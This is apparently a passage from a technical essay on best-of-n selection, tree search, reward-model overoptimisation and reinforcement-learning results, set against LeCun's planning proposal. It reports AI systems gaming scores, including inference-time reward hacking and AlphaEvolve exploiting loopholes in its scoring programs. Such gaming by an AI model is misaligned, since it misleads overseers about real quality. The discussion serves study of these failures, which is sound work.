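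Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the table, the formula's value at $n=64$ exceeds 3.0 nats, the divergence of a model that always writes the excellent answer. For long free-text responses, where two draws are almost never identical, the bound is close to exact.

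It grows slowly. Going from 64 draws to 10,000 takes 156 times as much computation and adds about 5 nats.

### Soft best-of-n and the best attainable trade-off

Best-of-n is slightly suboptimal for the KL-penalised objective. Best-of-4 reaches an average reward of 0.95 at a divergence of 0.46 nats, but a tilted distribution with the same average reward (at $\beta\approx0.81$) has a divergence of only 0.40 nats.

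Soft best-of-n gets closer to the tilted distribution by choosing among the draws at random, with a bias towards high scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give the procedure. Draw $n$ responses, score them, and return response $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}}$$

If four draws contain two poor answers, an adequate one and an excellent one, the procedure selects the excellent answer 61% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta=0.25$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches picking a draw uniformly at random, which is equivalent to sampling from the reference model. With $\beta$ fixed, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as the number of draws grows, because a sum over the draws replaces the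 sum over all responses, which is infeasible to compute.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the highest average reward that any model can reach at a given KL divergence. They show that the optimal gain in reward equals $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the three-answer example at $\beta=1$, the two divergences are 0.25 and 0.21 nats, and their sum, 0.46, equals the rise in average reward from 0.35 to 0.81. They also show how to estimate the whole trade-off curve from samples of the untrained model by weighting each sample by $e^{r/\beta}$.

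They then compared three methods against the curve on two tasks. A 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model responded to prompts meant to elicit harmful text. Best-of-n, with up to 10,000 draws, lay on or near the curve throughout. The reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

Part of that agreement may come from the method. An estimate based on 10,000 samples cannot exceed the reward of the best sample, which is roughly what best-of-10,000 returns, so the two should agree at the largest divergences whatever the true optimum is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues concede that their estimates converge slowly there. The result is more convincing at moderate divergences, but it concerns only the score that the methods optimised, and a response can be optimal for a reward model and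 still be poor.

The result means that a network never trained on a reward can, with a few lines of selection code around it, come nearer to optimal for that reward than a network trained on it. Developers can also train another network to imitate the outputs that best-of-n selects, as Meta did for Llama 2 according to Beirami and colleagues. If the imitation succeeds, the new network gives the same outputs in a single draw. LeCun's remark that there is no search is then true of the new network but not of the system with selection code, even though their answers are indistinguishable.

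### Reward hacking without a hacker

Picking the response with the highest of many imperfect scores favours responses that the reward model overrates. In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turn this into a definition. Let $\theta$ be a setting, such as the number of draws, that raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence as it increases. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if there is a threshold $\theta^\dagger$ such that

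$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_{\text{true}}(y)\big]<\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta^\dagger}}\big[r_{\text{true}}(y)\big]\qquad\text{for every }\theta>\theta^\dagger$$

while the proxy reward keeps rising. The hacking threshold is the setting at which the true reward peaks.

Suppose that, in the three-answer example, one response in a thousand contains flattering nonsense that the reward model scores 3, although it is worth 0, and that poor answers become less likely by the same amount. The average true reward is 0.94 with 4 draws and 1.53 with 16, and it peaks at 1.84 with 64. With 1,000 draws, the nonsense is selected 63% of the time and the average true reward falls to 0.74, lower than with 4 draws.

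Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under conditions that best-of-n meets, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who can measure true reward on some test prompts therefore has at most one turning point to look for. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it does not imply that the true reward must eventually fall.

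The definition doesn't require the network to aim for a high score. The reference model could already produce the nonsense, and the selection code selected it. Reward hacking by a system that selects outputs is therefore no evidence that the network inside it aims at the reward.

### Why selection depends on what the reference model covers

Selection can only return responses that the base model generates. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the chance that best-of-n finds a high-reward response depends on the total probability $p$ that the base model gives to such responses. This chance is $1-(1-p)^n$.

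Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found a less obvious limit, which remains even with unlimited draws. They define the coverage of a desirable policy $\pi^*$ as

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. A policy that always gives the excellent answer has $C = 1/0.05 = 20$. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's responses, every method that samples and scores responses will in some cases fall short of the desirable policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With $\varepsilon^2=0.01$, this minimum shortfall is 0.11 points at $C=20$ and 0.56 at $C=500$.

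This is because errors on rare responses have little effect on the average error. If one type of response appears once in 500 draws, the reward model can be wrong by 2.2 points every time it appears and still have an average squared error of 0.01. A search through hundreds of draws brings up these rare responses.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n gets worse once $n$ is too large, and that it can do worse than a more cautious algorithm. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, disagree about the second point. (Block worked on both papers.) They argue that an average true reward often means little, because people compare responses instead of scoring them. They measure how often the chosen response beats one from the reference model, and by this standard best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal. Coverage is still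 necessary under this measure, and reward hacking still occurs at large $n$. They therefore propose a variant that penalises responses which are too unlikely under the reference model, and prove that its performance does not decline as $n$ grows.

### Beam search with a process reward model

Scoring only complete responses wastes computation when a mistake appears early. Beirami and colleagues note that selecting one block at a time generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many samples.

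Beam search applies this idea to reasoning. It needs a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as well as the end. A typical run keeps four partial solutions:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps for each partial solution, which makes 16 extended ones.
2. The process reward model scores all 16.
3. The program keeps the best four and discards the other 12.
4. It repeats this until the solutions are complete, and returns the one with the highest score.

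Developers train the network that produces the scores beforehand, using labels for individual steps. They either have people mark each step as right or wrong, or have a language model finish the solution many times from each step and count how often the final answer is correct. With the second kind of label, the score estimates the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues as usual. The score is then similar to the soft value in reinforcement learning theory, which also measures how well a piece of text tends to turn out. In beam search, though, a separate network computes the value explicitly while the system is answering.

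For the same amount of generated text, selecting at each step can succeed much more often than selecting among complete solutions. Suppose a problem needs ten steps in a row, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. A complete solution is then right 0.6% of the time, so best-of-4 with a perfect verifier generates 40 steps and succeeds about 2.4% of the time. If the program instead draws four versions of each step, and a perfect process reward model picks a correct one whenever there is one, it also generates 40 steps but succeeds 77% of the time.

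Process reward models make mistakes in practice. If one scores four plausible but wrong steps above the right one, a beam search that keeps four candidates discards the right step and never returns to it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can go back. It keeps a tree in which each node is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next step, and it decides where to spend effort according to how earlier attempts turned out. One round goes like this:

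1. *Selection.* Starting from the prompt, the program follows branches down the tree until it reaches a node that it has not yet expanded.
2. *Expansion.* The language model writes several possible next steps, which become new branches.
3. *Evaluation.* The program estimates how promising a new node is. It can let the language model finish the solution and check the result with a verifier, or it can ask a trained value network.
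4. *Backup.* It adds the result to the running averages of all the nodes on the path.

In the first step, a common rule is to take the branch $a$ at node $s$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the branch so far, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count the visits to the node and the branch, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. Suppose $c=1$ and the program has passed through a node ten times. It tried step A eight times with four successes, and step B twice with none. A scores 1.04 and B scores 1.07, so B gets another try despite its record. If that fails too, B drops to 0.89 and the program returns to A. After a fixed number of rounds, it commits to the step that it visited most often.

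When a verifier checks finished solutions, the value estimates come from actual outcomes, so the average for a promising but false start falls as attempts from it fail. However, every evaluation may require a complete solution. A value network is faster, but its errors then affect which paths the search explores, much as scoring errors do in beam search.

In both procedures the objective is external to the language model, which proposes steps the same way it would without a search. LeCun says a language model on its own lacks this kind of search.

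### Majority voting

Majority voting also samples many solutions, but it uses no reward model or verifier. It returns the most common final answer.

With enough samples, voting finds the model's most probable final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Suppose a model answers 391 to an arithmetic problem 40% of the time and spreads its other answers over many different numbers. Voting then makes 391 almost certain to be chosen. This is a large gain if 391 is correct, but if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the right answer, voting will almost always select that mistake.

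With the three answers, voting returns the poor one nearly every time, since 70% of the draws are poor, whereas best-of-64 returns the excellent one 96% of the time. Agreement with the model's other answers could be called an objective, but this score comes entirely from the model's own distribution. Voting therefore makes the model's most common answer more likely, and a developer cannot use it to select for anything that the model does not already tend to produce.

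### Comparison with a planner of LeCun's kind

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot controller that implements LeCun's objective-driven design on a small scale. The controller searches for actions whose predicted results score low on a cost function. Meta built it while LeCun was its chief AI scientist.

The researchers trained a world model on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given a camera image and a movement, the model predicts an abstract representation of what the camera will show next. A person gives the robot a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for the movements that minimise

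$$\mathcal{E}(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\big\|\,P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s,z)-z_{\text{goal}}\,\big\|_1$$

Here $s$ is the arm's current position and $z$ is the representation of the current image. $P$ is the representation that the world model predicts after the movements, and $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the representation of the goal image.

To minimise this, the planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws hundreds of action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, and keeps those that end closest to the goal. Each round of this is close to best-of-n selection. The planner then shifts and narrows the distribution to fit the sequences it kept, and draws again. After several rounds, it takes the average of the final distribution as its plan. The robot carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

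The main difference in the search is that the planner uses the results of each round to choose where to sample next. Best-of-n keeps drawing from the same reference model, so a rare response is no more likely on the thousandth draw than on the first. Updating the sampling distribution makes the planner less dependent on its starting point, but it can also lead the search to regions where the world model is wrong. The researchers guard against this by limiting each movement to about 13 cm, because the world model was trained on few large movements. This limit has the same purpose as a KL penalty.

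*V-JEPA 2* describes no other hard constraint on the actions. The planner minimises only the distance to the goal, so it has no equivalent of a guardrail. If the quickest predicted way to the goal knocked over a glass, that would count against it only if it made the final image look less like the picture of the goal. The existing planner thus has the search and prediction of LeCun's proposal but lacks the guardrails that were supposed to make it safe.

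Systems that select text can have guardrails too. A developer can discard every response that a safety classifier flags before ranking the rest, and have the program refuse if none is left. This is a hard constraint, so it is stricter than the weighted guardrail costs in LeCun's diagram, but it is only as reliable as the classifier.

The remaining difference is that one system scores text and the other scores predicted consequences. A reward model may consider likely consequences if it learned to in training, but nothing in the procedure requires this. In programming the difference largely disappears, because a verifier can run the code and check the actual result instead of predicting it. This fits LeCun's concession that language models do well in coding and mathematics.

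Scoring predicted states also has difficulties. *V-JEPA 2* reports that the model's predictions become less accurate further into the future, and that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. LeCun makes both criticisms of language models. The researchers got the robot to pick up an object and put it elsewhere by supplying pictures of two intermediate goals and switching from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps.

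### Is generating and filtering too expensive?

On The Information Bottleneck in December 2025, LeCun said that generating many outputs and filtering them is a far too expensive way to make language models safe.

The arithmetic supports him when good outputs are rare. If one draw in 100 is acceptable, 100 draws still fail to produce an acceptable one 37% of the time. Getting the failure rate down to 1% takes 459 draws per answer. But if half of draws are acceptable, seven are enough for that.

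Reinforcement learning changes which of these cases applies. With a reward of 1 for acceptable outputs and $\beta=0.25$, the optimal model raises a success rate of 1% to 36%, so 11 draws are as likely to include an acceptable output as 459 were before. Scoring steps instead of complete responses can bring a further reduction of similar size. LeCun's objection is therefore strong against filtering the output of a model without this training, but much weaker against combining training with search.

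The planner from LeCun's own side also generates and filters candidates. In a timed test that looked one action ahead, V-JEPA 2 evaluated 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 for every movement of the arm, in 16 seconds. This was feasible because each candidate is just a few numbers and the world model predicts an abstract representation. The same kind of planner using Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes to evaluate a tenth as many candidates, which made the abstract model about 150 times faster per candidate. V-JEPA 2 also moved a cup to its target in 80% of trials, against none for Cosmos, though there were only ten trials per task. This is decent evidence for LeCun's view that searching in an abstract representation takes less computation, at least compared with generating video, but the experiment did not include a comparison with generating text.

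Even with unlimited computation, a filter would make mistakes, and these matter most when acceptable outputs are rare, which is the case LeCun has in mind. Suppose one output in 100 is acceptable and the filter passes every acceptable output along with 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 draws, it passes 100 good outputs and 99 bad ones, so the user gets a bad answer about half the time, and drawing more outputs does not lower that rate.

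## Experiments on selecting and searching harder

In theory, selecting harder on an imperfect score can eventually make the answers worse, but the theory doesn't specify how soon. Measuring this requires the true reward of a great many responses, and paying people to judge them all would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges.

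### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label the better response in each pair, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, separately with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning (PPO), and tracked the gold score, which neither method used.

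The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted one curve to each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the initial slope and $\beta$ determines how soon the curve bends down. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. The gain is already 0.99 at 16 draws, and it is still 1.16 at 60,000. With constants like these, most of the benefit comes early and the decline is slow.

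Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. They say the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

It's less obvious why the gold score should fall at all. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings a fixed fraction of a point of gold reward:

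$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, so the gold score never falls. It did fall, so the proxies' errors must have been of another kind. They may have been heavy-tailed, for example, or hard selection may favour types of response for which the proxy's scores are systematically wrong.

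Larger proxy reward models reached higher peaks in gold reward. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard two methods optimise. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

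### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the proxies, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

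$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. A divergence of $K$ nats allows roughly as much selection as choosing the best of $e^K$ responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. So $m$ is at most roughly the smaller of $e^K$ and $2pM$.

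To test the part about data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxies, this peak closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2=0.992$). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), but a linear function of $M$ fitted badly (0.571). For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than every alternative they tried. The pattern held slightly less closely when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

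This growth is extremely slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500. If the formula keeps holding, getting the same gain again would take 4,000 times as much data, or about 1.2 billion comparisons. So collecting more preferences moves the peak but probably won't remove the problem. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

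### Attempts to avoid the fall

A developer has to locate the hacking threshold to stop before the true reward falls. Khalaf and colleagues built HedgeTune to do this. It uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to calculate the setting at which the true reward stops rising. The setting can be the number of draws or, in soft best-of-n, how strongly the choice favours high scores.

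The first test of soft best-of-n used an artificial case with 60,000 responses to one prompt. The proxy matched the true reward exactly except among its top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws.

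In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model and applied them to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where the true reward rose and then fell, tuning held it at the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy. Tuning prevents the decline but doesn't improve the proxy, so it doesn't raise the peak for a given selection method. It also requires some true scores, and the best setting for one set of prompts may be wrong for another.

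HedgeTune picks one setting for all prompts, while *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule to each prompt, using only the candidates' proxy scores. Its method moves between soft best-of-n, which weights a response by the exponential of its score, and a more cautious rule from Huang and colleagues, which makes the weight roughly proportional to the score. If two responses score 0.5 and 1, and the exponential is $e^{r/0.1}$, soft best-of-n gives the higher one 148 times as much weight, and the cautious rule gives it about twice as much. When many candidates score close to the maximum, the method moves towards the cautious rule, because choosing the highest score then risks selecting the proxy's errors. When high scores are rare, it selects more aggressively.

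Hsu and colleagues ran most of their tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the true reward was whether the answer was correct, not another reward model's score. They paired three language models with four reward models and drew up to 1,024 responses. Best-of-n typically gained accuracy at first and lost some of it later. The cautious rule avoided the loss but stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally did best, though its advantage varied. It beat every other method with Mistral-7B on competition mathematics, but only equalled best-of-n with a Llama model on college science questions, and was about as conservative as the cautious rule with a Gemma model on school mathematics. The researchers show the remaining hacking as curves but give no overall number. They also warn that their estimate of how crowded the top scores are can be unreliable with fewer than 50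 draws.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine the scores of several models using weights learned from 200 questions with known answers. To test the effect of a faulty reward, they gave a vision-language model science questions together with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set. The model alone was right 63.4% of the time. A system that follows only the proxy is exactly as accurate as the proxy, so a proxy that is right 30% of the time lowers the system's accuracy to 30%. Their method avoided this by giving the proxy less weight as it got worse. The weight became negative once the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, because a proxy that is reliably wrong helps to rule out answers.

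In the other experiment, four small language models scored candidate answers to school mathematics problems by the probability they assigned to each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over runs with 20 to 200 draws.

| Model writing the answers | One answer | Best-of-n | Weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
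| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement came from selecting among answers, and the learned weights added at most 3.4 points to the best version of best-of-n. For the answers of the two weakest models, most of the weight went to scores from Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model. Wang and colleagues ran all the experiments on one desktop graphics card, and the results may not carry over to much larger models.

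### What search gains when nobody can check the answer

Selection can also greatly improve performance. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, summarises 2024 work by Snell and colleagues as showing that spending more computation on generating and selecting answers can be more effective than making the model larger. The selector can also score intermediate steps. Hsu and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Faria and Smith that uses process rewards to guide repeated random sampling, and note that it takes far more computation than choosing once among finished responses.

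Johan Land, an independent researcher, built his system for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Many rules fit the examples but fail on the new grid, so a program can't confirm an answer by testing the rule on the examples.

For each puzzle, the system does the following:

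1. Several models produce up to 29 candidate answers. Some reason in text, some work from images and some write code. If the early candidates agree, the system skips the rest to save money.
2. Three judges, which are also language models, each read all the candidates with their full reasoning in one long prompt and name the two best. They may also put together an answer of their own.
3. A judge's first choice gets two points and its second choice one. The two answers with the most points become the system's two permitted guesses.

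ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the system on private puzzles. The system solved 72.9% of them at $38.99 per puzzle, the highest verified score at the time, while the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2%. That gap reflects both selection and the use of several models in several ways, so Land's comparison with majority voting isolates the effect of the judges better. On the public puzzles, using judges solved seven more cases than voting did, and the judges accounted for 13% of the total cost. The right answer to a hard puzzle is often in the minority, but a judge that reads the reasoning can sometimes recognise it.

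The judges can't solve a puzzle if no candidate is close to correct. In one puzzle, the coloured shapes look like spaceships, and the solver has to move particles from inside each ship to its nose. All 29 candidates were wrong. Land also found that having models refine their earlier answers lowered the score, because the candidates became too similar.

LeCun complained that a language model lacks a component that checks candidate solutions. In Land's system, a language model does the checking, itself writing one token at a time. It makes mistakes, but it evidently adds something beyond counting votes.

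### Proof checkers and scoring programs

A search can safely go on much longer if its checker never accepts a wrong answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a proof checker accepts one only if every step is valid. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026). That score was in the silver-medal range, although the systems took much longer than the contest allows.

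A sound proof checker removes the winner's curse. Every proof that passes is valid, so a million attempts can't give a worse result than ten, and once a proof has passed there is no score left to raise. Errors can still enter when someone translates the problem into the formal language. If the translator forgets to say that a number must be positive, the search may find a valid proof that uses zero and doesn't answer the original question.

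AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, works on problems where some solutions are better than others. Gemini models repeatedly rewrite a program, a scoring program rates each version, and an evolutionary search builds on the versions that score well. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* lists uses ranging from data-centre scheduling to matrix multiplication.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains the scoring with a simple geometric example. The evolving program outputs the positions of some centres. A fixed scoring program rejects malformed output, computes the radius that those centres give, and returns it as the score, sometimes with a small deduction for numerical instability. The search uses no knowledge of geometry and keeps whatever increases the score. Mathematicians still have to design a score that reflects the mathematics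 and prove anything general that the results suggest.

Designing such a score is hard. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, but the scorer checked it only at separate points. Suppose a function has to be positive between 0 and 1 and the scorer checks only every hundredth. The function $\cos(200\pi x)$ equals 1 at each of those points but is negative over half of the interval. Other loopholes arose when the scorer relied on cheap language models, whose judgments were unreliable.

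The guardrail costs in LeCun's design are more like these scoring programs than like a proof checker, so a planner that minimises them would tend to find plans that have low costs but are unsafe.

### Whether the model or the selector does the optimising

In one of these experiments, Khalaf and colleagues took 12,600 responses per prompt from a dataset that other researchers had already published, and trained their own proxy rewards to rank them. The language model could not have been optimising for these proxies, because it wrote the responses before the proxies existed. In some runs, the true reward still rose and then fell as the number of responses drawn increased, so selecting from a fixed set of responses is enough to produce reward hacking.

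A different proxy would have selected different outputs from the same set. The whole system therefore behaves as an optimiser of the proxy, with the failures that come from optimising a proxy, even though the model's weights never changed.

Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This held for reinforcement learning as well as best-of-n. A larger model should exploit a proxy more if doing so takes skill, so the result is evidence that it doesn't. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, both small and old by current standards.

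These results don't rule out that language models have objectives of their own. A model that wrote every response to please a grader could produce the same rising and falling curve once a selector ranked its responses. The reinforcement learning runs don't settle the question either, even though training changed the model's weights, because their curves resemble the best-of-n curves, which can arise without any goal in the model.

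AlphaEvolve is harder to interpret because Gemini sees earlier programs when it writes each new one. Gemini may have detected a flaw in the scoring and written a program to exploit it, or it may have produced the exploit by chance and the search kept it because it scored highly. The final program would look the same in both cases. Researchers could learn more by measuring how often the model proposes an exploit before any selection, and whether that rate rises when the model can read the scoring code.

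## Experiments on what outcome-based training changes

Selecting among a language model's outputs doesn't change its weights, so the objective stops affecting its answers once selection stops. Outcome-based reinforcement learning does change the weights, so the model answers differently even when nobody compares its outputs. Researchers disagree about whether this training only makes the model more likely to write solutions it already wrote occasionally, or gives it new ways of solving problems.

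### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known public experiment. The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, started from one of the company's base models, which are trained only to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but the team skipped that stage because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. They named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

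A program computed the reward by fixed rules, without assessing the content of the model's reasoning. The reward had two equally weighted parts. One depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer, or on how code performed on a set of tests. The other depended on whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.

The team's longer technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes training with GRPO. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or more than five million responses over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. With a weight that small, the optimum is practically the reference model with the wrong answers removed. The team also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty discouraged departures from the original model only during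 the first 400.

Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also grew longer, and more of them contained checks and alternative approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common at one point during training. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in length purely to the model's own adaptation. This slightly overstates it, because they doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. But the model was not rewarded for length itself, so longer responses presumably became more common because they were more often correct.

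The finished model answers by writing a single chain of thought and then a solution, sampling one token at a time like any other language model. No outside program proposes alternatives, scores them or returns to an earlier branch. If the model tries two approaches, it writes them out one after the other. *DeepSeek-R1* contrasts this with majority voting and Monte Carlo tree search because the model writes few tokens for an easy problem and many for a hard one. The model still sometimes reasons at great length about simple questions.

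*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces how DeepSeek's project developed, describes two attempts to add search that the team abandoned early on. One used process reward models, which failed because individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and their correctness is hard to judge. Using a trained network as the judge also led to reward hacking, and the network needed repeated retraining. The other attempt used tree search, but the team could not train a good enough value network to guide it, so the model could not keep improving by learning from its own searches.

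After training, majority voting over 16 responses raised R1-Zero's AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%, so selecting among responses still helped. One team's failures with search also don't show that search is useless. But a large gain in reasoning evidently did not require the kind of search that LeCun says language models lack.

DeepSeek-R1, the model that DeepSeek released for general use, went through more training stages than R1-Zero, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. In one stage, DeepSeek generated responses, kept the good ones and fine-tuned the model on them. It used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

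### What pass@k measures

A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could come about in very different ways. To tell them apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. In practice, they draw $n$ responses to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

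which is the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ include a correct one. With 2 correct responses out of 64, pass@8 is 24%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and after training it solves A on 90% and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 16% to 45%. But with seven attempts at each problem, the base model is slightly ahead, at 52% against 50%, and with 128 attempts it reaches 96% while the trained model stays at 50%. Training has made the model more accurate but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

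Reinforcement learning theory doesn't predict that loss. At the KL-penalised optimum, the success rate rises on every problem that the reference model can sometimes solve, and with $\beta=0.25$ it would go from 2% to 53% on B. A model that loses B has therefore not reached the optimum. One likely reason is that a group of 16 responses has only a 28% chance of containing a correct solution to B, and a group without one provides no learning signal, while the updates for A change weights that B also depends on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that, as a result, the problems that most require a new way of reasoning provide no signal for learning one.

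### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossing curves in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. On AIME, one trained model led by nearly 30% with one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Results were similar for coding and for questions about images.

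With hundreds of attempts, a base model could get numerical answers right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Of the 25 problems that the base model solved on less than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. Lucky guesses are hardly possible in coding, because a program has to pass every test.

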